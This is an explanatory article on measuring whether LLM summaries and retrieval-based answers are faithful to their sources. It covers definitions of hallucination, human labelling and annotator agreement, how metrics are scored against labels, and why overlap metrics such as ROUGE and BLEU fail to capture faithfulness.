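# Checking whether summaries and retrieval-based answers are faithful to their sources: from word overlap to LLM judges

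## What counts as a faithful summary or answer

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People use them to summarize documents and to answer questions based on them, but a model can write something that the document does not support. A summary of a patient's record may mention a drug the patient never took, and an answer about a shop's refund policy may include a deadline that isn't in the policy. Researchers call a text faithful, or factually consistent, when its source supports everything in it. To measure faithfulness, they must first decide what "supports" means, and people often disagree about this in hard cases.

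Early summarisation programs mostly copied out a document's most important sentences, whereas abstractive summarisation produces new ones. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe an abstractive summary as one that keeps the important information but puts it in the summariser's own words. They note that human summarisers naturally draw on what they already know. A program that writes its own sentences can easily introduce errors, such as reporting that a losing candidate won. Programs that copy sentences rarely make this kind of error, though they may choose the wrong sentences.

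In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches passages relevant to a question, and a language model then uses them to write an answer. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and stored each one as a list of numbers representing its content. A retriever turned each question into a similar list and picked the passages that matched it best, and a language model called BART wrote an answer from the question and passages together. A RAG system can draw on both the passages, which its operators can read and replace, and whatever the model absorbed in training, which they can neither read nor replace. Among questions in one standard set for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% correctly.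 Clues in the passages may explain some of those correct answers, and the model's memory presumably explains the rest.

### Source, reference and claim

The source is the document, or the set of retrieved passages, on which a generated text should rest. The reference is a summary or answer that a person has written, with which an evaluator compares the generated one. An invented news item shows the difference:

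- **Source:** "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday by seven votes to four. Work will start in March."
- **Reference:** "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday."
- **Summary A:** "The council rejected the bridge on Tuesday."
- **Summary B:** "Councillors voted for the bridge."

Summary A is unfaithful even though it differs from the reference in only one word, while Summary B is faithful and shares only "the bridge" with the reference. A faithful summary can also include information that the reference leaves out, such as "Work on the bridge will start in March", which comes straight from the source.

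A claim is one checkable statement from a generated text. The reference above contains two, that the council approved the bridge and that it did so on Tuesday. Many claims make sense only in context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and gets the answer "25 years old". A checker has to expand this answer into the full statement that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out before comparing it with the source.

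A checker looks for entailment, also known as natural language inference (NLI). One text entails another when a person who read the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction. The news item entails Summary B, but Summary B does not entail the news item, because it omits the day, the count and the starting date. A source that does not entail a claim may contradict it, as the news item contradicts Summary A, or may neither support nor contradict it, as with a claim that the bridge will cost £4 million. Rashkin and colleagues offer a test that needs no training in logic. The checker puts "According to the source" in front of the claim and asks whether an ordinary reader would accept the result.

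Most texts contain several claims, so an evaluator also needs a way to combine the verdicts. Under the strict rule, a text is faithful only if its source *S* entails every one of its claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. Rashkin and colleagues apply this rule to whole outputs, so one unsupported phrase makes the whole output fail. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prompts an LLM to apply it to single sentences and to reject a sentence when in doubt. Under the strict rule, texts with more claims are more likely to fail. If each claim had a 98% chance of being entailed, independently of the others, a text with five claims would pass about 90% of the time and a text with twenty about 67%.

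### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose someone asks a RAG system what a permit costs. The page it retrieves gives the fee as £20, but the fee is now £25. The answer "£20" is faithful to the page but false. If the model answers "£25" because the new figure was in its training data, the answer is true but unfaithful. Factuality is the usual term for truth about the world, whether or not the source contains it.

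The operator can fix the false "£20" answer by updating the page. The "£25" answer is more awkward. It helps this user, but the user cannot confirm it from the page, and a model that answers from memory may produce an outdated figure as readily as a current one. Faithfulness and truth can also differ when the source is simply wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of difficult summaries with human labels, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is then unfaithful, even though it is correct.

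Here, hallucination means content that the source does not support. Many writers use the word more broadly. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace it to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence, and describe how it came to cover false statements of any kind. In one of their examples, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they treat as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In the permit case, £25 is the error if the page takes precedence, and £20 is the error if the current price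 list does.

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination distorts what is in the source, as Summary A does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader could not infer from the source, such as a price for the bridge. Their main example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another gave the year of the election, 2016, which is correct but extrinsic because the article never mentioned it. The journalist who wrote the reference summary added the same year, so a reference can also be unfaithful to the source.

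The meanings of these terms have since changed. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, uses "intrinsic" for anything unsupported by the material the model received with the request, and "extrinsic" for anything unsupported by the model's training data. By these definitions, both errors about the London election are intrinsic.

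### The dispute over true additions

Researchers disagree about whether to count an addition like "2016" as an error. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found no consensus, but they considered an addition acceptable if it improves the summary and agrees with both the document and background knowledge. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) supports this view with the example of a news report that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The machine-written summary identifies him as Jean-Claude Juncker, President of the European Commission, which helps readers who don't follow European politics. Annotators checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries by BART. They found that 15.5% were true additions, and 14.8% were additions that were false or that they could not confirm.

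Those two figures also support a strict rule against additions. They imply that an addition in one of these summaries had only about an even chance of being correct, and that a reader could not tell from the source whether it was. The odds were far worse in the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested, where over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Allowing true additions also makes checking more work, because the checker has to find out whether each addition is true as well as compare the summary with its source.

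Counting true additions as hallucinations can change which model looks best. Bao and colleagues label clear hallucinations "benign" if a reader would accept them because common sense, logic or world knowledge supports them. They tested ten models on passages chosen for difficulty. When they counted only "unwanted" and "questionable" hallucinations, 62% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one, which put it fifth. When they also counted benign ones, the figure was 84% and the model fell to joint seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second place to first. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states whether it includes true additions, and it is safest to report them separately.

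### Borderline cases

**Inference from the source.** Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. But inferences vary in strength. "Eleven councillors voted on the bridge" requires only adding seven and four, while "The bridge divided the council" requires a judgment about what counts as division. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, found many inferences that were plausible but not certain. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is probably true but never stated. The researchers named this pattern circumstantial inference. It accounted for about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller LLM, Alpaca, and 1% of those in summaries by BART. A wrong guess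 about a family tie may do little harm, but wrongly inferring diabetes from talk of blood sugar when summarizing a medical consultation could do a great deal.

**Background knowledge.** A newspaper reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will read that as a paraphrase. Other readers will find no support for it, because only outside knowledge connects the jacket with the tournament. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, from whom this example comes, created a separate label for such sentences, "Out-Dependent". A sentence *s* belongs there if the document *D* does not entail it but *D* together with world knowledge *E* does:

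*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*

Knowledge of the language does not count as part of *E*. In the bridge example, "Work will start in spring" would be Out-Dependent, since a reader can infer it from "March" only by knowing that the bridge is in the northern hemisphere. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues examined were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous, with readings that led to different verdicts. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were plainly unfaithful and another 16% fell into these two classes, so an evaluator who counted both classes as errors would report an error rate of about 22% instead of 6%.

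**Omission that misleads.** Summary B loses nothing essential by leaving out the vote count. But if the source had added "provided that the government pays half the cost", a summary that reported only the approval would give the wrong impression. Rashkin and colleagues fail an output that misrepresents its source by leaving out important context. Other omissions deprive the reader of something important without distorting what remains, which makes a summary incomplete rather than unfaithful. Both kinds are hard to detect because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to check. The checker has to start from the source, decide which facts matter and look for each of them in the summary. A summary can score high on faithfulness and still have serious gaps. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review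 of 147 AI-generated summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations.

**Vague wording.** A summary can stay close to the words of its source and still claim more. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 LLM summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. They checked whether the summaries changed past-tense findings to the present tense, dropped numbers or the restriction to the people studied, or turned findings into recommendations. One abstract reported that a procedure on the veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. The summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option", but an operation can be performed successfully without curing the patient. Three of the ten models, all in use in early 2025, broadened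 conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt; Claude models did so least. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether conclusions went beyond the original, not whether they were true. Summary B has a slight version of the same problem. "Councillors voted for the bridge" is faithful if it means that the council as a body voted in favour, but a reader could think that all the councillors agreed, when four voted against.

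### Three generations of metrics

A metric is an automatic method that gives a text a score or a verdict. Overlap metrics, the oldest generation, count the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written reference; ROUGE and BLEU are the best known. The next generation compares the text with the source, using entailment classifiers and verifiers (models trained to decide whether a source supports a claim) or methods that break the text into questions or claims and check each one. The newest generation uses LLM judges, which are general-purpose LLMs that receive the source, the generated text and a set of instructions, and return a verdict.

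## Human labels and the reasons for automating them

Evaluators test a metric by comparing its results with labels from people who have read the source. Whoever collects the labels has to decide what these annotators will label, what instructions they get, how many of them see each item and what to do when they disagree.

### Making a labelled sample

An annotator can label a whole text, a sentence, a single claim or a span, meaning the exact words that lack support. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of whole summaries. Sixteen models each summarised the same 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a large set of news stories with bullet-point summaries. Five crowd workers, recruited through an online marketplace, and three experts who had written about summarisation rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (faithfulness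 to the source). This produced 12,800 sets of ratings.

A 3 for consistency doesn't show which statement is wrong. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, tried rating whole summaries in a pilot and gave it up, partly for this reason and partly because annotators agreed less. Instead, three crowd workers read each sentence in the context of its summary, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose the type of error. Applied to the news item about the council's bridge, the seven types look like this:

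| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | What happened | "The council rejected the bridge." |
| Entity | Who or what was involved | "The government approved the bridge." |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | "The council approved the bridge on Friday." |
| Coreference | A pronoun points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "She approved the bridge on Tuesday." |
| Discourse link | The order or cause of events | "The council approved the bridge after work had started." |
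| Out of article | The source does not contain it | "The bridge will cost £4 million." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The bridge council approved have Tuesday." |

Pagnoni and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful if most annotators found an error in at least one of its sentences, and 60% of their 2,250 summaries were unfaithful. In the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which average three sentences, the most common errors were wrong entities and pronouns with wrong or missing referents. In the single-sentence summaries of XSum, another news collection, the most common were information not in the article and wrong entities. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than an average rating, because pronoun errors and added information probably need different fixes.

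Instructions have to be clear to people who have never heard of entailment. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, asked workers whether each sentence was "correct given the information in the article", and offered "unclear" as a third answer. Their interface highlighted the source sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence, which saves time but may draw attention away from evidence elsewhere. Pagnoni and colleagues gave new workers a tutorial and admitted only those who scored above 85% on a test. During the task, they kept inserting sentences with artificial errors to check whether workers were still paying attention.

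### How far annotators agree

When nearly all texts are faithful, two annotators will often agree by luck. Suppose each of them calls 90 of 100 summaries faithful and 10 unfaithful, and their verdicts match on 90. Random labelling in the same proportions would produce about 82 matches, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

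A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In this example, the second annotator agrees on only five of the ten summaries that the first calls unfaithful, which the 90% figure doesn't show. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles rating scales.

The three annotators in FRANK reached a κ of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. On average 91% of them sided with the majority, but with three people and a yes-or-no question that share is always at least 67%. They agreed less on the type of error (κ = 0.39). Their majority verdicts matched an expert's closely (κ = 0.86), so voting seems to have removed many individual mistakes, although the expert checked only 20 summaries.

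In SummEval, agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, and agreement rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores in this second round, so some of the rise may be due to deference. The averaged crowd ratings had a correlation of about zero with the experts' ratings. One summary described a palace guard's fall and claimed that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd gave it 3.4. Another summary was accurate but repetitive, at one point including the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd workers seem to have rated each criterion by much the same general impression of the summary.

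Results for long summaries are similar. In a trial reported in *LongEval* (2023), annotators looked for planted errors. Crowd workers with good records were right 62% of the time (κ = 0.15), and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time (κ = 0.71). But Pagnoni and colleagues hired from the same marketplace as both of these studies, so crowd workers can do the work if the task is small enough and the screening strict enough.

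### What reliable labels cost

Falke and colleagues measured how many crowd workers they needed to label each sentence. They collected 14 labels for each of 140 sentences, merged them with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable workers, and compared the result with labels from two people in their laboratory. Agreement was substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a κ of 0.74. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, by Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), cites the same experiment as needing 12 labels per item for a κ of 0.75. Kryściński and colleagues had tried crowdsourcing labels to test FactCC, their trained classifier, but found the quality too low and labelled 1,434 sentences themselves.

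Falke and colleagues paid $0.20 per worker for each summary, so nine workers cost $1.80. *UniSumEval* (2024) paid far more for more detailed labels, spending over $30,000 on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each. Its workers had passed an English test and labelled each summary for three qualities. Many teams may take less care, since a survey cited in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found that only 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

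For its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to check how AI assistants answer questions about the news. A total of 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters reviewed 3,062 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Most of the answers were to the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. After written and video briefings, the journalists marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, which would remove false alarms but is a poor way to find errors that a journalist had missed.

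Of the answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. That figure covers more than unfaithfulness, because it includes answers that lacked context or were wrong about the world. The sourcing criterion is a closer measure, since it covered whether the cited sources supported the claims. On that criterion, 31% of answers had a significant issue, although this includes answers that cited no source. Gemini's rate was 72%, while the others' ranged from 15% to 24%.

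### Why evaluators automate

The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October. By then ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU called for methods that would allow faster, more frequent and larger evaluations. Human labelling can be fast, and *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* mentions a team that gathered 7,000 crowd labels in a day. But each label applies only to the text that was labelled, so when a developer changes a prompt or trains a new version, somebody has to label the new summaries. Comparing 20 versions on 500 documents takes 10,000 new labels. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) describe large-scale manual evaluation as costly and cumbersome, and give this as the reason for the long effort to build automatic metrics.

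Two other uses rule out human labelling almost entirely. One is some kinds of training, where a model writes large numbers of answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, point out that even a large LLM is impractical for scoring at that volume, which is one reason to build small verifiers. The other is live monitoring, where a company checks each answer before a customer sees it. Seo and colleagues found that a difficult claim took a person about four minutes to check. At that pace, a service that gives 10,000 answers a day, each with a single claim, would need more than 80 people working eight-hour shifts, and customers would have to wait for their answers.

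### Scoring a metric against the labels

If 10 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, a metric that passes every summary agrees with the labels 90% of the time but is useless, because it catches none of the unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful summaries passed, is only 50%.

| Metric | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
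|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Checks the source | 6 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 87% | 75% |

The metric that checks the source scores lower than the other on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks it higher, but can make a metric seem more reliable than it is. The better metric wrongly flags only 10% of faithful summaries, but because these outnumber unfaithful ones nine to one, 9 of its 15 flags are wrong.

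Many metrics produce a score, and somebody must choose a threshold below which a text fails. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful text scores lower than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Ten unfaithful and 90 faithful summaries form 900 such pairs. If the unfaithful summary scores lower in 765 of them and no pairs are tied, the AUC is 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The AUC helps compare metrics before anyone has set a threshold, but a metric with a high AUC can still perform badly at the threshold an operator uses.

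When the human labels are ratings, researchers usually report the correlation between them and the metric's scores, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the humans, minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Four items form six pairs, so if five are in the same order and one is reversed, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

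Agreement can be measured at the example level, which shows whether the metric judges individual summaries correctly, or at the system level, which shows whether its average scores rank systems correctly. If 10% of system X's summaries and 30% of system Y's are unfaithful, the metric that catches 60% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones will flag about 15% of X's summaries and 25% of Y's. It ranks the two systems correctly even though it misses 40% of the unfaithful summaries. That might be good enough for a developer choosing between X and Y, but it shouldn't be for a hospital screening individual summaries.

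Averaging helps only if the metric makes the same kinds of mistakes on both systems. If X paraphrases more and the metric wrongly flags 25% of its faithful summaries, X's flag rate rises to about 29% and the ranking reverses. Noise in the human labels also matters less at system level. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues cite earlier work in which inconsistent annotators left the ranking of systems stable but disrupted the ranking of individual summaries. In *SummEval*, the overlap metric ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with references, had a system-level tau of 0.53 on consistency, so it put about three quarters of system pairs in the experts' order. Many of those pairs were close to ties, since most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5.

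### Labels that forgive errors

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct. Most collections for testing faithfulness metrics have one label per summary, which is supposed to follow the strict rule. *Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, tests whether annotators apply that rule. Five LLM judges gave every sentence a 1 if the source supported it and a 0 if not. The researchers then combined the verdicts for each summary in two ways, by minimum and by mean, and checked which result correlated better with the human label. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum follows the strict rule and gives 0, while the mean gives partial credit of 0.67.

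The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and three sizes of Qwen3, all fairly small models that anyone can download. One false alarm from a judge drops the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean, so judge errors alone could make the mean look better. The researchers therefore calculated how high a judge's error rate could be before the comparison stopped being informative. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on one benchmark and 32.2% on another, and on the other two any rate below 50% was acceptable. A person then labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and every judge's error rate was under its limit.

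The researchers also looked at summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 such summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted better | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
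| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The correlation evidence is clearest on HaluEval, which has 20,000 examples. For the largest Qwen3 model, the correlation was 0.39 with the minimum and 0.47 with the mean, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. On AggreFact-Other, the correlation with the mean was higher by 0.03 to 0.11, and each correlation had a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08. The evidence on the remaining two benchmarks is mixed, but a simulation showed that this does not rule out averaging in their labels. Even if 60% of the labels on AggreFact-CNN came from averaging, the correlation with the mean would be only 0.03 higher. The researchers also repeated the comparison within sentences, using smaller claims from two other datasets, and the mean fitted better for every judge.

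HaluEval's strong result needs some caution because its examples include CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, some with leftover website text. A "faithful" label on one of those may reflect how the dataset was built more than anyone's judgment of it. The manual review is small, includes only ten sentences from DiverSumm, and covers only sentences on which all five judges agreed. The results also depend on the prompt, how software split the summaries into sentences, and how the benchmarks' different labelling schemes were converted to a single yes or no.

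The study also does not establish why annotators pass these summaries. They may notice an error and forgive it because the rest is sound, or they may miss it. An annotator who overlooks half of all bad sentences will still fail a summary with four of them more often than a summary with one, so the labels will follow the mean even if no annotator deliberately averages.

When annotators pass summaries that contain errors, a lenient metric can agree with their labels more often than a strict one. For example, if they passed a ten-sentence summary with one invented detail, a checker that misses the detail scores higher than one that finds it. The strictest checker therefore may not rank first by agreement with human labels. Models trained on these labels may learn the same leniency.

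### Labels that are wrong or have no right answer

Seo and colleagues found many errors in the opposite direction. They drew claims from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, removed those that made no sense alone or copied the source, and kept 1,749. Four LLMs checked each claim. Two of the researchers examined a case by hand if at least one model disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges approved that model's reasoning. Of the 344 cases they examined, the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. Wrong and ambiguous labels thus made up about 16% of the 1,749 claims, and the true share is probably higher because nobody examined the labels that all four models agreed with.

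On AggreFact-CNN, the clean-up cut unsupported claims from 47 to 21 and raised supported ones from 47 to 62, so the original annotators had often been too strict. *Averaging Bias* manually reviewed only summaries already labelled "faithful", so it could not have found such errors. It also found the fewest suspicious summaries on AggreFact-CNN. Annotators evidently err in both directions, in proportions that vary by benchmark.

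The ambiguous cases resemble borderline cases of faithfulness in general. In 38%, the source was incomplete or indirect, for instance giving only part of a name that the claim gave in full. In 30%, the wording had more than one reading. In 20%, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, and in 10%, on how much rounding to allow. Checking one claim required outside knowledge because it used "Red Devils", Manchester United's nickname, where the football report had "United". The researchers themselves agreed on only 52% of the cases in their first round.

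Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth of nine as three larger general models overtook it. The original labels had evidently understated the larger models' ability, but the clean-up may also have favoured them. Four LLMs chose which labels to question, and the researchers read the LLMs' reasoning before deciding. The researchers left those four out of the ranking, but OpenAI's o1, which gained a place, comes from the same company as two of them and may make similar judgments.

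## Scoring by word overlap with a reference

Overlap metrics compare a text with a human-written reference, without using the source. A high score shows that the text resembles the reference, which is evidence of faithfulness only if texts that resemble a faithful reference are usually faithful too. BLEU, introduced for translations in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004, both became standard.

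### Counting shared words

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* adjacent words. ROUGE-1 compares the single words of two texts, and ROUGE-2 compares their pairs of adjacent words:

recall = shared *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

precision = shared *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the summary

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match. Recall falls when a summary leaves out words that are in the reference, and precision falls when it includes words that are not in the reference. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) originally used recall alone, which made sense when all systems had to write summaries of the same length and could not raise their scores by writing more. Later papers usually report F1, often multiplied by 100.

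In the bridge example, the reference is "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday", which has seven words and six pairs. Summary A, with "rejected" in place of "approved", shares six of the words and four of the pairs. Summary B, "Councillors voted for the bridge", shares two of its five words and one of its four pairs with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 precision is therefore 2/5, its recall is 2/7 and its F1 is 0.33.

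ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the LCS length divided by the reference length, precision is the LCS length divided by the summary length, and F1 combines them as before. For Summary A, the LCS is "the council the bridge on Tuesday", six words out of seven.

BLEU uses only precision. It takes the precision *p* for sequences of one to four words, calculates their geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

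BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the generated text. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

| Metric | Summary A (unfaithful) | Summary B (faithful) |
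|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |

Summary B gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and one zero makes the product zero. BLEU normally pools the counts from an entire test set, so this seldom happens. The unfaithful summary scores far higher on all four metrics.

Lin designed ROUGE-L partly to deal with changes of word order. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, so they tie on ROUGE-2, but they score 0.75 and 0.50 on ROUGE-L. Neither score helps when the order is right and one word is wrong. "Police killed the hostage" names the wrong victim, while "police kill the gunman" only gets the verb form wrong, yet both score 0.75 on ROUGE-L, and the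 sentence with the wrong victim scores higher on ROUGE-2, at 0.67 to 0.33.

### Matching embeddings instead of words

Summary B scores badly because it is a paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) set out to solve this problem in *BERTScore*. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which means nearly the same as the reference.

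BERTScore relies on BERT, a language model that converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding depends on the rest of the sentence, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The metric measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, and it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. For a reference *x* with tokens *x*ᵢ and a generated text *y* with tokens *y*ⱼ:

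recall = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

precision = (1/|*y*|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

F1 again combines the two. Users can give rare words more weight. The raw scores fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version in which zero is the average score for a million random pairs of sentences.

They tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and it generally agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. They did not test it on summaries. In the bridge example, it should raise Summary B's score, since "voted for" can now match "approved". But it would probably lower Summary A's score only slightly. Six of its seven words have an exact counterpart in the reference, and "approved" and "rejected" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

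### Why overlap suited early summarisers

ROUGE grew out of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most summarization systems of the early 2000s copied sentences from the source, so the main question was whether they had picked the right ones.

DUC's assessors answered it by hand, as Lin explains in a companion paper, *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*. For each sentence or clause of a human summary, they marked the parts of the system's summary that shared its content and estimated how much of that content those parts covered. Even a simple evaluation of this kind would take more than 3,000 hours. The ratings were also not very consistent. When the same summary appeared under different systems' names in the single-document task, assessors agreed with their own earlier ratings only about 82% of the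 time.

ROUGE approximated these coverage scores well. For 100-word summaries of single documents in the 2002 data, Lin found correlations of up to 0.99 between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average coverage scores. Correlations were weaker for summaries of several documents. In the 2001 data, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and coverage was 0.48, rising to 0.86 when Lin removed common words such as "the" and "of". These correlations don't show whether ROUGE measures faithfulness, because the assessors, like ROUGE, compared each summary with a human summary and not with the source.

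Researchers kept using ROUGE after systems that wrote their own sentences became common. It needs no annotators, and the same texts always get the same score, so researchers can compare a new system's result with results from years before. References were also free, because news sites had already published them. XSum, for example, uses the opening sentences of 226,711 BBC stories. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński and colleagues list several extensions of ROUGE that allow for synonyms or paraphrases, but none was widely adopted. One reason may be that researchers who switched could no longer have compared their results with older scores.

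### Evidence that overlap does not measure faithfulness

By 2019 the change in systems had made unfaithful summaries common. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual errors in 60 of them. In one article, a teacher named Brady Olson tackled a gunman at his school, but in the summary Olson "opened fire on Monday morning". The name, place, day and shooting all come from the article, and a summary can share all of those words with a reference and still identify the wrong man as the gunman.

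They also tested ROUGE directly. Thirteen systems summarised the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and five people rated each summary for consistency with the article, among other qualities. The consistency ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.08 with ROUGE-1, 0.03 with ROUGE-2 and 0.07 with ROUGE-L. With ten references per article, which allow for more ways of wording a summary, the highest of the three correlations was 0.03. When the researchers compared rankings of systems instead of raw scores, Kendall's tau for consistency was 0.27 to 0.30.

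These ratings may understate how well ROUGE performs. They came from ordinary English speakers, and in *SummEval* crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with those of experts. ROUGE also did no better on relevance (0.07 at most), the quality closest to its original purpose, which suggests that noisy ratings lowered all the figures. Agreement was somewhat better for the systems that copied sentences, with a tau of 0.38 to 0.49 for consistency. This fits the history of the metric, though only three of the thirteen systems worked this way.

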